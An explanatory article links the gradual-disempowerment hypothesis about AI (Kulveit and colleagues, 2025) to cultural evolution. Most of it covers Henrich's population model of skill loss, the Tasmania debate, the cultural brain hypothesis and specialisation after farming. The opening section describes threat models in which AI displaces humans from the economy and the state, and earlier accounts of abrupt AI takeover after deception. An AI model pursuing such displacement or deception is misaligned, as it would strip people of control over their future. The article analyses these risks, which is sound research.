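# Agriculture and cultural evolution as precedents for gradual disempowerment by AI

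## What is the argument from agriculture to AI?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence (AI) without a sudden takeover. Humans would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaced their participation in each. Some researchers look for historical precedents, and one candidate is the long change in human life that gathered pace with farming, about 10,000 years ago. On this reading, societies accumulated far more knowledge than any of their members had. People specialised, lost some of their own abilities and came to rely on one another for what they could no longer do. Societies with more knowledge then pushed aside those with less. AI may extend this pattern, with humanity as a whole on the weaker side.

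Disempowerment is about who makes decisions, whereas many comparisons of AI with farming are about whether people's lives get better or worse. The Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* notes that early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and calls the change a raw deal for many ordinary people, at least at first. Jared Diamond had earlier taken a similar view of farming in Discover's *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. The Conversation's *Farming left us better fed but not necessarily better led* is closer to the argument about disempowerment. It says that leaders in hunter-gatherer groups could guide a discussion but could not force anyone to follow, whereas after farming began an elite monopolised resources and commanded other people's labour. Power there passed from many people to a few, and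 the argument about AI adds the possibility that it passes from people to the systems they live in.

### Gradual disempowerment

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In most earlier accounts of an AI catastrophe, machines seize control abruptly, perhaps after a period of deception. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires only that AI keeps improving until it competes successfully with people in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship.

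Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, culture and states serve people tolerably well today, and that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because the systems cannot run without human labour, attention and, to some degree, consent. The systems have therefore had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

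In their example, a customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their part, mostly out of self-interest. The customer can pay for it mainly because they also do useful work for somebody. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore supply most of the work and most of the demand. If AI did the work instead, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

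Governments similarly depend on taxes from their citizens' labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead would have little incentive to give its citizens representation. People also could not rely on one system to protect them from another, because companies that gained from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence both law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would lead people to let AI gradually disempower them. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that hands decisions to faster and cheaper machines. Expectations add to the pressure, because people who believe that AI will soon do a job stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the replacement more likely.

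In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through a basic income or by owning capital, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

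The authors also presented the case in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It has since drawn critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the case alongside a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume technical progress in AI will continue without interruption.

Because the hypothesis describes something new, its supporters look for partial precedents in history. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave the interviewer Robert Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. It owned the land and had the political connections, but it had little share in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. English kings also began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. These changes affected a small class over a few centuries, whereas farming affected nearly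 everyone over thousands of years. Connecting farming with AI requires a theory of how societies gain knowledge.

### Cultural evolution and cumulative culture

Cultural evolution is change in a population's skills, beliefs and institutions through copying, variation and selective retention. The concept deliberately parallels Darwin's theory. According to *Not by transmission alone*, it requires that somebody invents a new behaviour or object, others adopt it, and some process preserves some inventions while others disappear.

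In a Sydney lecture, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Michael Muthukrishna* (2024), the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna gives Hawaiian pizza as an everyday example. A Greek immigrant to Canada who had worked in a Chinese restaurant liked its sweet-and-sour dishes, and put tinned pineapple on a ham and cheese pizza. Other cooks copied the recipe and customers kept ordering it. Many other toppings tried in the same years must have disappeared.

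Cumulative culture is knowledge built up over generations until no one could invent it alone in a lifetime. *Eureka!*, a paper on innovation, describes its hallmark as repeated modification that makes a practice more complex or more efficient. Arithmetic is an example. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, note that many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", while others counted on parts of the body and stopped at 10, 12, 17 or 28. Written numerals came later, then place value (the rule that the 2 in 21 stands for twenty) and a sign for zero. The numerals now used almost everywhere developed largely in India and reached Europe through Persia and the Islamic world, despite resistance from European elites. Children today learn this system in a few years and can solve problems that the cleverest adults of earlier societies could not have solved.

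Muthukrishna and his frequent co-author Joseph Henrich supply most of the theory behind the argument from agriculture. Henrich works in Harvard's department of human evolutionary biology and wrote *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Muthukrishna trained as an engineer before earning a doctorate in psychology. He wrote *A Theory of Everyone* (2023) and in 2024 was associate professor of economic psychology at the London School of Economics. Their field is called dual inheritance theory or gene–culture coevolution. Its researchers treat culture as a second line of inheritance alongside genes and borrow their mathematics from population genetics.

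Models from the 1980s found that copying others works best when the environment is neither very stable nor very unstable, as Muthukrishna explains in a podcast interview, Mindscape's *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*. Genes have time to adapt to a very stable environment, while in a very unstable one old knowledge is useless and each animal must learn by trial and error. Between these extremes, parents and grandparents know things worth copying, such as where the group found water in a drought that only the oldest can remember. Building on such work, Henrich and Muthukrishna developed the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that brains evolved mainly to acquire, store and manage learned knowledge, much of it copied from others. They also gave the name "collective brain" to a connected population that stores, recombines and improves knowledge.

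### From the Ice Age to writing

Human dependence on culture is much older than farming. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, begin their account about 60,000 years ago, when a group of people left Africa. By around 12,000 years ago, humans had settled most of the planet's major ecosystems, including rainforest, desert and tundra. They did this largely with new tools, techniques and customs, and only slightly through genetic change.

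The Holocene, the warm period since the last Ice Age, began about 11,700 years ago. Roughly 10,000 years ago, people in different parts of the world began to domesticate plants and animals. Villages grew, and in the fourth millennium BC the first large cities arose in southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq. Writing appeared there shortly before 3000 BC, at first mainly for keeping accounts, and it allowed a society to keep information that no living person remembered. By then, farming was about half as old as it is today.

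### The five steps

The argument joins claims from several writers into a chain, which runs as follows.

1. Collective knowledge outgrew individuals. Each generation added to what it received, until a society held more than any one person could learn or rediscover.
2. Individuals became dependent on that knowledge. They could no longer live as they did, or in many places live at all, without tools and skills that other people supplied.
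3. Their own capacities declined. As others took over part of the mental work, people lost abilities that their ancestors had needed, and average brain size may have fallen.
4. Societies with more knowledge displaced those with less. Farmers took the land of foragers, and larger and better-equipped states later conquered or absorbed smaller societies.
5. AI may stand to humans as those societies stood to others. A civilisation of AI systems could come to know more and do more than the human one beside it, and humans could end up at its margins.

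The first part of the chain, up to the decline in capacities, concerns a person and their society. The rest, starting with the displacement of foragers, concerns two societies, one of which outcompetes the other. AI could fit either description, as a store of knowledge people rely on or as a rival they can't keep up with. The parts are also partly independent, so someone who doubts that human brains shrank can still believe that farmers displaced foragers and worry about what that implies.

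Muthukrishna and Henrich firmly hold the opening claim, that collective knowledge outgrew individuals, and write that no human alive could recreate their world in a single lifetime. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), a modelling paper by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues including Henrich, adds an account of how collective knowledge kept growing after brains had reached a size that made birth dangerous. People divided the information among themselves, and eventually the labour too. The idea also appears in writing about machines. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes from Henrich's 2015 book the conclusion that much of human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in what generations have passed on.

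Muthukrishna and Henrich are equally explicit about dependence. They describe human brains as entirely dependent on acquiring culture, and mention explorers who failed to survive in unfamiliar country because they lacked the local know-how. Muthukrishna's favourite evidence is cooking. He told his Sydney audience that human jaws are too weak and human guts too short for a diet of raw food alone, yet people have no genes for making a fire and must learn it from someone. People also don't notice how much they take on trust. He told Mindscape that most people who brush their teeth twice a day can say something about plaque but have no good causal account of why brushing works. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, which he co-wrote, makes the general point that people at best partly understand most things they use, and believe they understand more.

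Henrich and Muthukrishna are far more guarded about declining capacities. They devote one sentence to the idea that the division of labour "may have reduced the selection pressures" that kept human brains large. They cite a 2021 paper by Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues for a fall in brain size over the past 20,000 years, but add that their own simulations offer other explanations. In one of these, from the 2018 modelling paper, a species that relies heavily on copying evolves smaller brains if it loses access to knowledge or copies less accurately. This is nearly the opposite of the cause in the five-step argument, in which brains shrink because shared knowledge is plentiful.

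Much of the 2023 article argues that culture makes individuals cleverer by giving them numbers, concepts and schooling. It also describes losses of particular skills. For example, children in many small-scale societies learn to find their way through forest or desert on foraging trips, and those who go to school often develop this ability less. But the claim that dependence causes a general decline in human capacities comes from other writers.

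Muthukrishna describes the displacement of less knowledgeable societies in his talks about *A Theory of Everyone*. He told Mindscape that farming let populations grow until they outcompeted hunter-gatherers and drove them to land unsuitable for crops, where hunter-gatherers still live today. The larger groups could then innovate more, and cities followed. This happened even though farming was bad for the farmers' health and made them shorter, as he said in Sydney. He applies the same pattern to the British Empire, which he describes as built on cheap coal. In his version, societies displace others mainly because they have more energy and more people, and knowledge matters because it gives them access to both. The five-step argument simplifies this to societies with more knowledge displacing those with less.

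The final comparison, which puts AI in the place of the stronger society, comes from the literature on AI risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans beside a culture run by AI to Indigenous cultures in North America, and their chapter on culture builds on *Machine Culture* (2023), a paper Henrich co-wrote. But their main argument is based on the incentives of present-day institutions and draws little on farming. They stress that earlier technologies made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks, and that even the cruellest past regimes still needed people.

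Muthukrishna himself is mostly hopeful about AI, which he calls a fourth line of information after genes, culture and individual experience. But the two groups of researchers have begun to meet. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announces a May 2026 gathering in Berkeley on life after artificial general intelligence, and lists Muthukrishna on "Cultural Evolution and Alignment" alongside David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors.

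## How can a society know more than any of its members?

Societies knew more than any one of their members long before writing existed, when all knowledge was held in people's memories and skills. Muthukrishna and Henrich explain how by comparing the people in a society to neurons in a collective brain. In their view, an invention doesn't need a lone genius, just as a thought isn't contained in any single neuron. Inventions come from many people who copy, alter and combine what others do, often without meaning to invent anything.

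### Where new ideas come from

Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sources of innovation: serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement.

Some innovations come from serendipity, or lucky accidents. Percy Spencer discovered the basis of the microwave oven when radar waves melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber touch a hot stove and saw that it became tougher instead of melting. Copying errors can also lead to improvements, as when a cook misremembers a recipe and makes it better. But luck helps only people who recognise it. Goodyear already knew the flaws of ordinary rubber from his contact with a rubber company.

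Recombination joins ideas that were previously separate. It would explain why several people so often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Darwin and Wallace, who each arrived at natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* and travelled widely among islands. The ideas already in circulation also limit what people can think of next. Wheelbarrows, pulleys and mills appeared only in Eurasia, the only place that had the wheel. Something similar happens in chimpanzees. When researchers hid honey in drilled logs, chimpanzees from communities that used dipping sticks made sticks to get it out. Those from communities without such tools ignored or threw away a stick that the researchers had already placed in the hole.

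Incremental improvement is the slow refinement of something that already exists. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan made versions that sold. Gutenberg improved the printing press somewhat, but he mainly popularised techniques that were already available.

Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that most of this evidence consists of examples. A list of famous accidents can't show what share of inventions came from deliberate work. They also acknowledge that millions of people shared a culture with Newton and Leibniz, but only those two invented calculus. They answer that individual ability matters but depends heavily on what a person has had the chance to learn. The argument from agriculture is compatible with individual genius, because it requires only that improvements can accumulate over generations.

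### What sets the pace

Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute the rate of innovation to sociality, the fidelity of transmission and the variance in transmission.

Sociality is how many people there are to learn from and how well connected they are. Fidelity is how accurately learners copy. Teaching, writing, a longer childhood, and simpler procedures with easily remembered steps all raise it. Variance is how much learners' results differ. Most departures from a good method make it worse, but if people choose carefully whom to copy, the failures disappear and the rare improvements spread. Among 68 countries, those whose people differ more in values and beliefs tend to innovate more.

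These influences can work against each other. In a very tightly connected group, everyone may copy the same few people, which reduces variety. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from that point and would gain from more connection.

### How many people does a skill need?

The three influences correspond to three quantities in an earlier model of how the average skill in a population changes from one generation to the next (Henrich 2004, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*).

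Suppose N people make fishhooks, some better than others. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best maker, and most do worse. The most common result falls short of the best maker's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. β measures how widely learners' results vary. Occasionally, through luck or experiment, a learner surpasses the person they copied.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the upper end. The curve suits the problem because picking the best from group after group tends to produce it. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak. The best of N people lies, on average, β × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm appears because very skilled people become rarer at a steady rate. To find someone better by one further β, a group needs about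 2.7 times as many people. *Model 9*, an online tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, derives the result step by step, and the reasoning comes down to this:

1. The best maker's skill is β × ln N above the old average.
2. The most common skill among the learners is α below the best maker's.
3. The learners' average is 0.577β above their most common skill.

Adding these together gives the change in average skill per generation:

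change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows when the result is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the break-even population, the number of learners at which skill holds steady:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The break-even population depends only on the ratio of α to β. For a fairly easy skill with a ratio of 7, it is e^6.423, or about 616 people. For a harder skill with a ratio of 9, it is e^8.423, or about 4,550. This modest increase in difficulty requires more than seven times as many people because success becomes much rarer. About one learner in 1,100 matches or surpasses the person they copied at a ratio of 7, and about one in 8,100 does at 9. Break-even takes somewhat fewer than 1,100 or 8,100 learners because those who succeed sometimes surpass the person they copied by a lot.

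The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 616 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,550 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

If a population of 5,000 learners falls to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, at about a quarter of its former pace. The harder skill, which was barely improving before, now gets worse every generation, even though nobody has become less intelligent. Each generation still copies the best maker it can find, but that maker is usually a little worse than the last one. A gifted individual may rediscover the old technique, but the next generation will probably lose it again in copying.

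Isolation has the same effect as a fall in population, because N is the number of people a learner could learn from, including those in neighbouring groups. A society that loses contact with its neighbours can lose skills even if its own population stays the same. New contact can raise N even if the population doesn't grow.

The model is deliberately crude and, as Mesoudi points out, lets skill rise or fall forever. One remedy is to let α grow as a skill becomes more elaborate and so harder to copy. Skill then rises until the break-even population equals the actual one, so the size of a population determines how difficult a skill it can support. The ratios of 7 and 9 are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would eventually estimate α and β for real tools.

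Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, so going from 50 learners to 100 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. Models that include recombination can behave differently. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* simulates separate populations whose migrants bring ideas together, and small changes in population in this model have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits.

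### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left a strait 200 km wide. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing spears with several prongs, and canoes of sewn bark.

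Archaeologists have direct evidence that some of the missing tools were lost. Tasmanians made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared altogether between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Warm clothing may have disappeared with them, since people probably used some of these tools to make it. Other items on Henrich's list, such as boomerangs, may never have existed in Tasmania. Even the loss of fishing is uncertain. Fish bones are common in older deposits and absent after about 3,800 years ago, but the archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

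About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich estimates that roughly 800 of them were learners of a given skill, assuming that men and women practised different crafts and leaving out children and older people. In the model, 800 learners are enough to improve the easier skill in the table but far too few to maintain the harder one. The record partly fits, because Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools declined. Henrich therefore rejects the older idea of a general decline in Tasmanian culture or minds.

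Other researchers have argued that Tasmanians gave up these tools for good reasons, for example because grease kept out the cold and wet better than clothing. In reply, Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived on a similarly cold and windy coast and also hunted seals and birds. Yet the Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with peoples to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples' tools for getting food, theirs tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest.

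These comparisons are evidence against climate as the explanation. But they cover too few societies to separate the effects of population and contact from those of other differences between the societies.

### Islands, cities and experiments

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) looked for the same pattern in ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania. Islands with more people or more contact with other islands tended to have more kinds of tools and more complex ones. The sample is small, but islands have clear boundaries, which makes it easier to tell who could learn from whom.

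Muthukrishna and Henrich add evidence from language. Efficient languages use shorter words for more predictable information. Among 11 European languages, those with more speakers did this more consistently, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.77 after allowing for the languages' shared ancestry. They call the result preliminary.

Larger modern cities have more patents and inventors per person. This is much weaker evidence for the model, because inventive people may move to large cities. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) describes the same problem with wages. Average wages are about 4% higher in American metropolitan areas with twice the population, but this doesn't show that city life makes anyone more productive.

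Experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide how many people each participant can learn from. Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) had successive generations of participants learn a task from those before them. Participants who could learn from several predecessors became more skilled than those who could learn from fewer. They learned mostly from the most successful predecessor but also borrowed from the next best. In another test, the researchers began with a generation of experts, as if a skilled society had suddenly lost contact with others. Skill fell faster, and to a lower level, when later participants had fewer people to learn from.

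In a laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex tool with a high reward. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one. This closely resembles what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania.

Other experiments have used tasks ranging from jigsaw puzzles to building virtual totem poles. Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no effect of group size, perhaps because their task was too easy for copying errors to matter. Together the experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they can't show how strongly it affected societies of thousands of people over thousands of years.

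### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the most thorough attack on the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. Their co-authors included Kline, Derex and Muthukrishna, whose own studies were at stake.

Vaesen and colleagues doubt that everyone copies the best. In their simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only a parent or simply did what most people did. Field studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had already considered this in 2004. If learners copy the best maker a proportion p of the time and a parent otherwise, his formula becomes:

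change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the break-even population stays the same unless p is zero. This result assumes that learners lose no skill when they copy a parent. If they also lose skill that way, the break-even population must be higher, because fewer of them have a real chance of matching the best maker.

Henrich and colleagues also interpret the field studies differently. They think people first learn from their parents and later copy someone better if they meet one. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters and respected healers. In another study in the Congo Basin, adults had changed the food taboos they first learned from their parents. Learners in a larger population are more likely to meet someone worth copying. The reply is persuasive on this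 point, since the model requires only that some people seek out experts.

The two sides also disagree about what makes a skill complex. Henrich treats a skill as complex if it is hard to copy, whereas the economist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how a thing's parts depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) modelled Simon's definition and found that population size mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues object that copying errors in those simulations were often so large that learners' results were almost random. Choosing a good teacher would then be pointless in a population of any size.

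People also may not abandon a tool when their skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community whose nets once caught 100 fish a day and now catch 90. It might keep using the nets, practise more, trade or eat something else. The counterargument is that some tools fail all at once. For example, if a society forgets how to make bowstrings, its knowledge of arrows becomes useless.

On Tasmania, the critics have the stronger argument. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If the critics are right, the one well-documented loss was of a simple skill, whereas Henrich's model predicts that difficult skills are lost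 first. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this case.

The broader evidence on toolkits is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Two supported population size. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits. The other six studies did not support population size, and in four of them toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food would run out. *Expanding the causal menu* notes that several surveys of hunter-gatherers also found that risk predicted toolkits better than population density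 did.

Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies used the wrong population size. The model's N is the number of people who share knowledge, but the studies counted members of a named group, who may have learned a great deal from their neighbours. This is a fair point and would help explain why the pattern appears on islands and not among well-connected foragers. It also makes the theory harder to test, because unmeasured contact could account for a negative result. A convincing test would have to measure contact first and then compare the tools.

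The disagreement continues. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, still maintains that larger and better-connected populations accumulate culture faster and can sustain more complex technology. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias write that researchers have known since the 1960s that larger societies tend to have more technologies and deeper divisions of labour. Researchers have not settled whether population drives culture, culture drives population, or something else drives both. Farming makes the question especially hard because it was an innovation that let populations grow.

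The first claim in the argument from agriculture still holds even if population size explains little about toolkits. The dispute over population size matters more for the later claim that larger societies displaced smaller ones because they knew more.

Vaesen and colleagues also suggest that large societies might have more complex tools because their members can specialise. A blacksmith who does nothing else gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally works metal. Specialisation reduces the number of people who learn each craft, which in Henrich's model should make skills harder to maintain. Neither of the two supportive toolkit studies controlled for specialisation.

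## How did knowledge grow beyond what one person can learn?

Human brains have roughly tripled in size since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, five to seven million years ago. For much of that time, our ancestors may have kept up with growing knowledge by evolving larger brains to store it. Muthukrishna and colleagues built their 2018 model of the cultural brain hypothesis to explain this increase in brain size. But larger brains became harder and harder to sustain, and people eventually found an easier way to add knowledge by dividing it among themselves.

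### A model of brains and knowledge

The model assumes that a larger brain requires more resources, that it can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps its owner survive or have more offspring. The knowledge can be about anything useful, from finding water to deceiving a rival.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at a human pace. Individuals inherit their brain size and their tendency to copy others instead of learning alone, with occasional mutations. They also inherit a tendency to learn from adults other than their parent, and some ability to pick out those who know most. They don't inherit knowledge, which every generation has to learn again:

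1. A newborn copies its parent or learns by trial and error.
2. It may then learn a second time, either alone or from another adult. This second round represents a longer childhood.
3. One individual in ten moves to another group.
4. Individuals die or survive, depending on their brain size and knowledge. The survivors reproduce, and those who know more tend to have more offspring.

What an individual can learn alone depends on the size of its own brain. What it can copy depends on how much its teacher knows and how much gets lost on the way. Copying is therefore nearly useless in a population that knows nothing, and a large brain without knowledge to fill it is a waste. The model expresses the cost as a chance of dying before reproduction:

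chance of dying = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here b is brain size and a is knowledge, which can't exceed b. λ measures how much knowledge improves survival in a particular environment. Because b is squared, doubling the size of a brain that holds no knowledge quadruples the risk.

When λ is 1, an individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying, and filling the brain with knowledge reduces this to about 9%. But an individual with a full brain of half the size has only a 2% chance. In this formula, the knowledge a larger brain can hold therefore never fully offsets the added risk of death, so larger brains must also lead to more births to be favored. Individuals who know more have a larger share of the offspring, and groups that know more can support more members.

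Growth becomes self-sustaining when these effects reinforce one another. Larger brains hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups. Larger groups offer more to copy, which favours still larger brains and longer childhoods. Muthukrishna and colleagues count a simulated species as having cumulative culture when a typical member would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning the average amount of knowledge alone.

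Few simulated species got that far. To do so, learners had to retain more than about 85% of what their teacher knew if the simulation began with copiers, and nearly all of it if it began with solo learners. The environment also had to reward knowledge well. The ancestors had to be good enough at solving problems alone to have knowledge worth copying, but not so good that copying offered them little. When the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, populations quickly evolved large brains for solo learning, lost the variation they needed to switch to copying, and often died out.

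The simulation results match some facts about real animals. Among simulated species that mainly copy, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.42 among solo learners. In primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61, and researchers have not found the same relationship in other kinds of animals. The match is much worse for the length of the juvenile period. Primates with larger brains have longer juvenile periods, with a correlation of 0.61, but the correlation among simulated copiers is only 0.17. Muthukrishna and colleagues reply that their measure is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period.

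Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found runaway growth in a separate simulation, so the result doesn't depend on one set of equations. Simulations like these show that culture could have driven the growth of the human brain, but not that it did.

### Energy, birth and time

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses 20–25% of the energy the body spends at rest. The brain's share of resting energy is about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In human children it is higher, at about 87% for a newborn and 44% for a five-year-old. According to *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations*, the human brain develops in childhood at the expense of the body's growth. Energy needs may have stopped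 human brains from evolving to be larger long before farming. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*, describes a study which found that the increase in brain size slowed about 300,000 years ago, under pressure from energy needs and climate.

Birth may be another limit on brain size. At the Hadassah Medical Center in Jerusalem, doctors performed unplanned caesareans in 16% of births where the baby's head size was above the 95th percentile, and in 7.8% of other births, according to Hadassah International's *Head circumference and C section important connection say Hadassah doctors*. Before caesareans were available, some of these births would probably have killed the mother or the child.

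It is less clear that birth held back the evolution of the brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna write that pregnancy became shorter as brains grew. An article in Sapiens disputes this, because human pregnancies last as long as expected for the mother's body size, or a little longer. Another Sapiens article suggests that childbirth may have become especially difficult only since farming began. If so, difficult births can't be why earlier foragers began to divide their knowledge, though the limits of energy and time would still apply to them.

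Today, the most familiar limit on how much one person can learn is time. A longer childhood leaves more time to learn, but someone has to feed the child for longer. Muthukrishna said on Mindscape that a high school education was once enough for a good job, but people later needed a degree, then a master's degree and an unpaid internship. He thinks the new biological limit is how late people can have children. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* gives the example of mathematics, where students who don't go on to a doctorate typically learn nothing developed after 1900.

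### Dividing the knowledge

Suppose each person can learn 100 skills. If everyone learns the same ones, the society has 100 skills, no matter how many people live in it.

Now suppose the society has ten trades. Everyone learns the same 40 skills, such as speaking the language and cooking, and each trade adds 60 of its own. The society has 40 + 10 × 60 = 640 skills. Each person still knows 100 of them, or about 16%, so nobody needs a larger brain or a longer childhood. With 20 trades, the society would have 1,240 skills, and each person would still know 100, or about 8%.

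If people had no skills in common, ten trades could cover 1,000 skills between them, but the people in those trades would struggle to work together. *Paradox of diversity* models this problem. A person who concentrates on a single field becomes very good at it but has little in common with other specialists, while one who spreads the same effort over every field can talk to everybody but knows little about anything. Larger populations can support narrower specialists. A small town may need one doctor who treats everything, while a doctor in New York can treat one small part of the kidney because other doctors cover the rest of the body.

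Each trade also needs enough learners. The easier skill in the earlier example had a break-even population of about 616, so ten separate trades of that difficulty would need about 6,160 learners, or somewhat fewer if specialists' extra practice helps.

In *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025), Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues found that limited memory can speed up invention. They simulated 300 people in 15 groups, who repeatedly paired up and tried to combine their tools into better ones. When people had unlimited memory and didn't pass new tools on to family and neighbours, the best tools reached the third stage of development. With sharing, they reached the eighth. When people shared tools but could each remember only eight, some populations reached the twelfth.

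In the simulation, people with limited memories forgot their worst tools, concentrated on fewer kinds and formed more links with groups that knew different things. The rules probably exaggerate the benefit of limited memory, because simulated people choose which tool to combine partly at random, and those with unlimited memory waste many attempts on obsolete tools. Real toolmakers can remember an obsolete tool without continuing to try it.

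*Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019) describes a model in which people in well-connected groups became more skilled, but they learned the same things and the group lost variety. Vinicius and colleagues object that the specialists in that model don't depend on one another. The disagreement matters because specialisation adds to a society's knowledge only if people specialise in different things. Vinicius and colleagues also think specialisation is hard to reverse, and they use the term "social ratcheting" for the point beyond which specialists can no longer make their products alone.

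### What foragers had and farming added

Foragers already divided some of their knowledge. In most known foraging societies, men did more of the hunting and women did more of the gathering, while older people remembered rare events such as droughts. In the invented society, two such groups with 60 skills each would bring the total to 160.

Some foragers specialised further. Vinicius and colleagues mention elephant hunters, song composers and public speakers in Central Africa, as well as healers who treat only infants, sorcery or family problems. In southern Africa, people exchanged ostrich eggshell beads at least 33,000 years ago. Only women make beads for a similar gift system there today, so the sexes may have divided this work in the past too. Chimpanzees differ somewhat in the tools they use, but there is little evidence that they exchange products or depend on one another's skills.

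Farming made it easier to practise a craft full-time. It fed more people from the same land, so a potter could find enough customers and apprentices nearby. Grain also keeps for months, so if ten farming families each grow a tenth more than they eat, they can store enough to feed an eleventh that does no farming. People who stay in one place can also use kilns and furnaces, which are too heavy to carry from camp to camp. Farming wasn't necessary for any of this. On the Pacific coast of North America, some foragers dried salmon, lived in permanent villages and supported skilled carvers. But farming spread these conditions much more widely.

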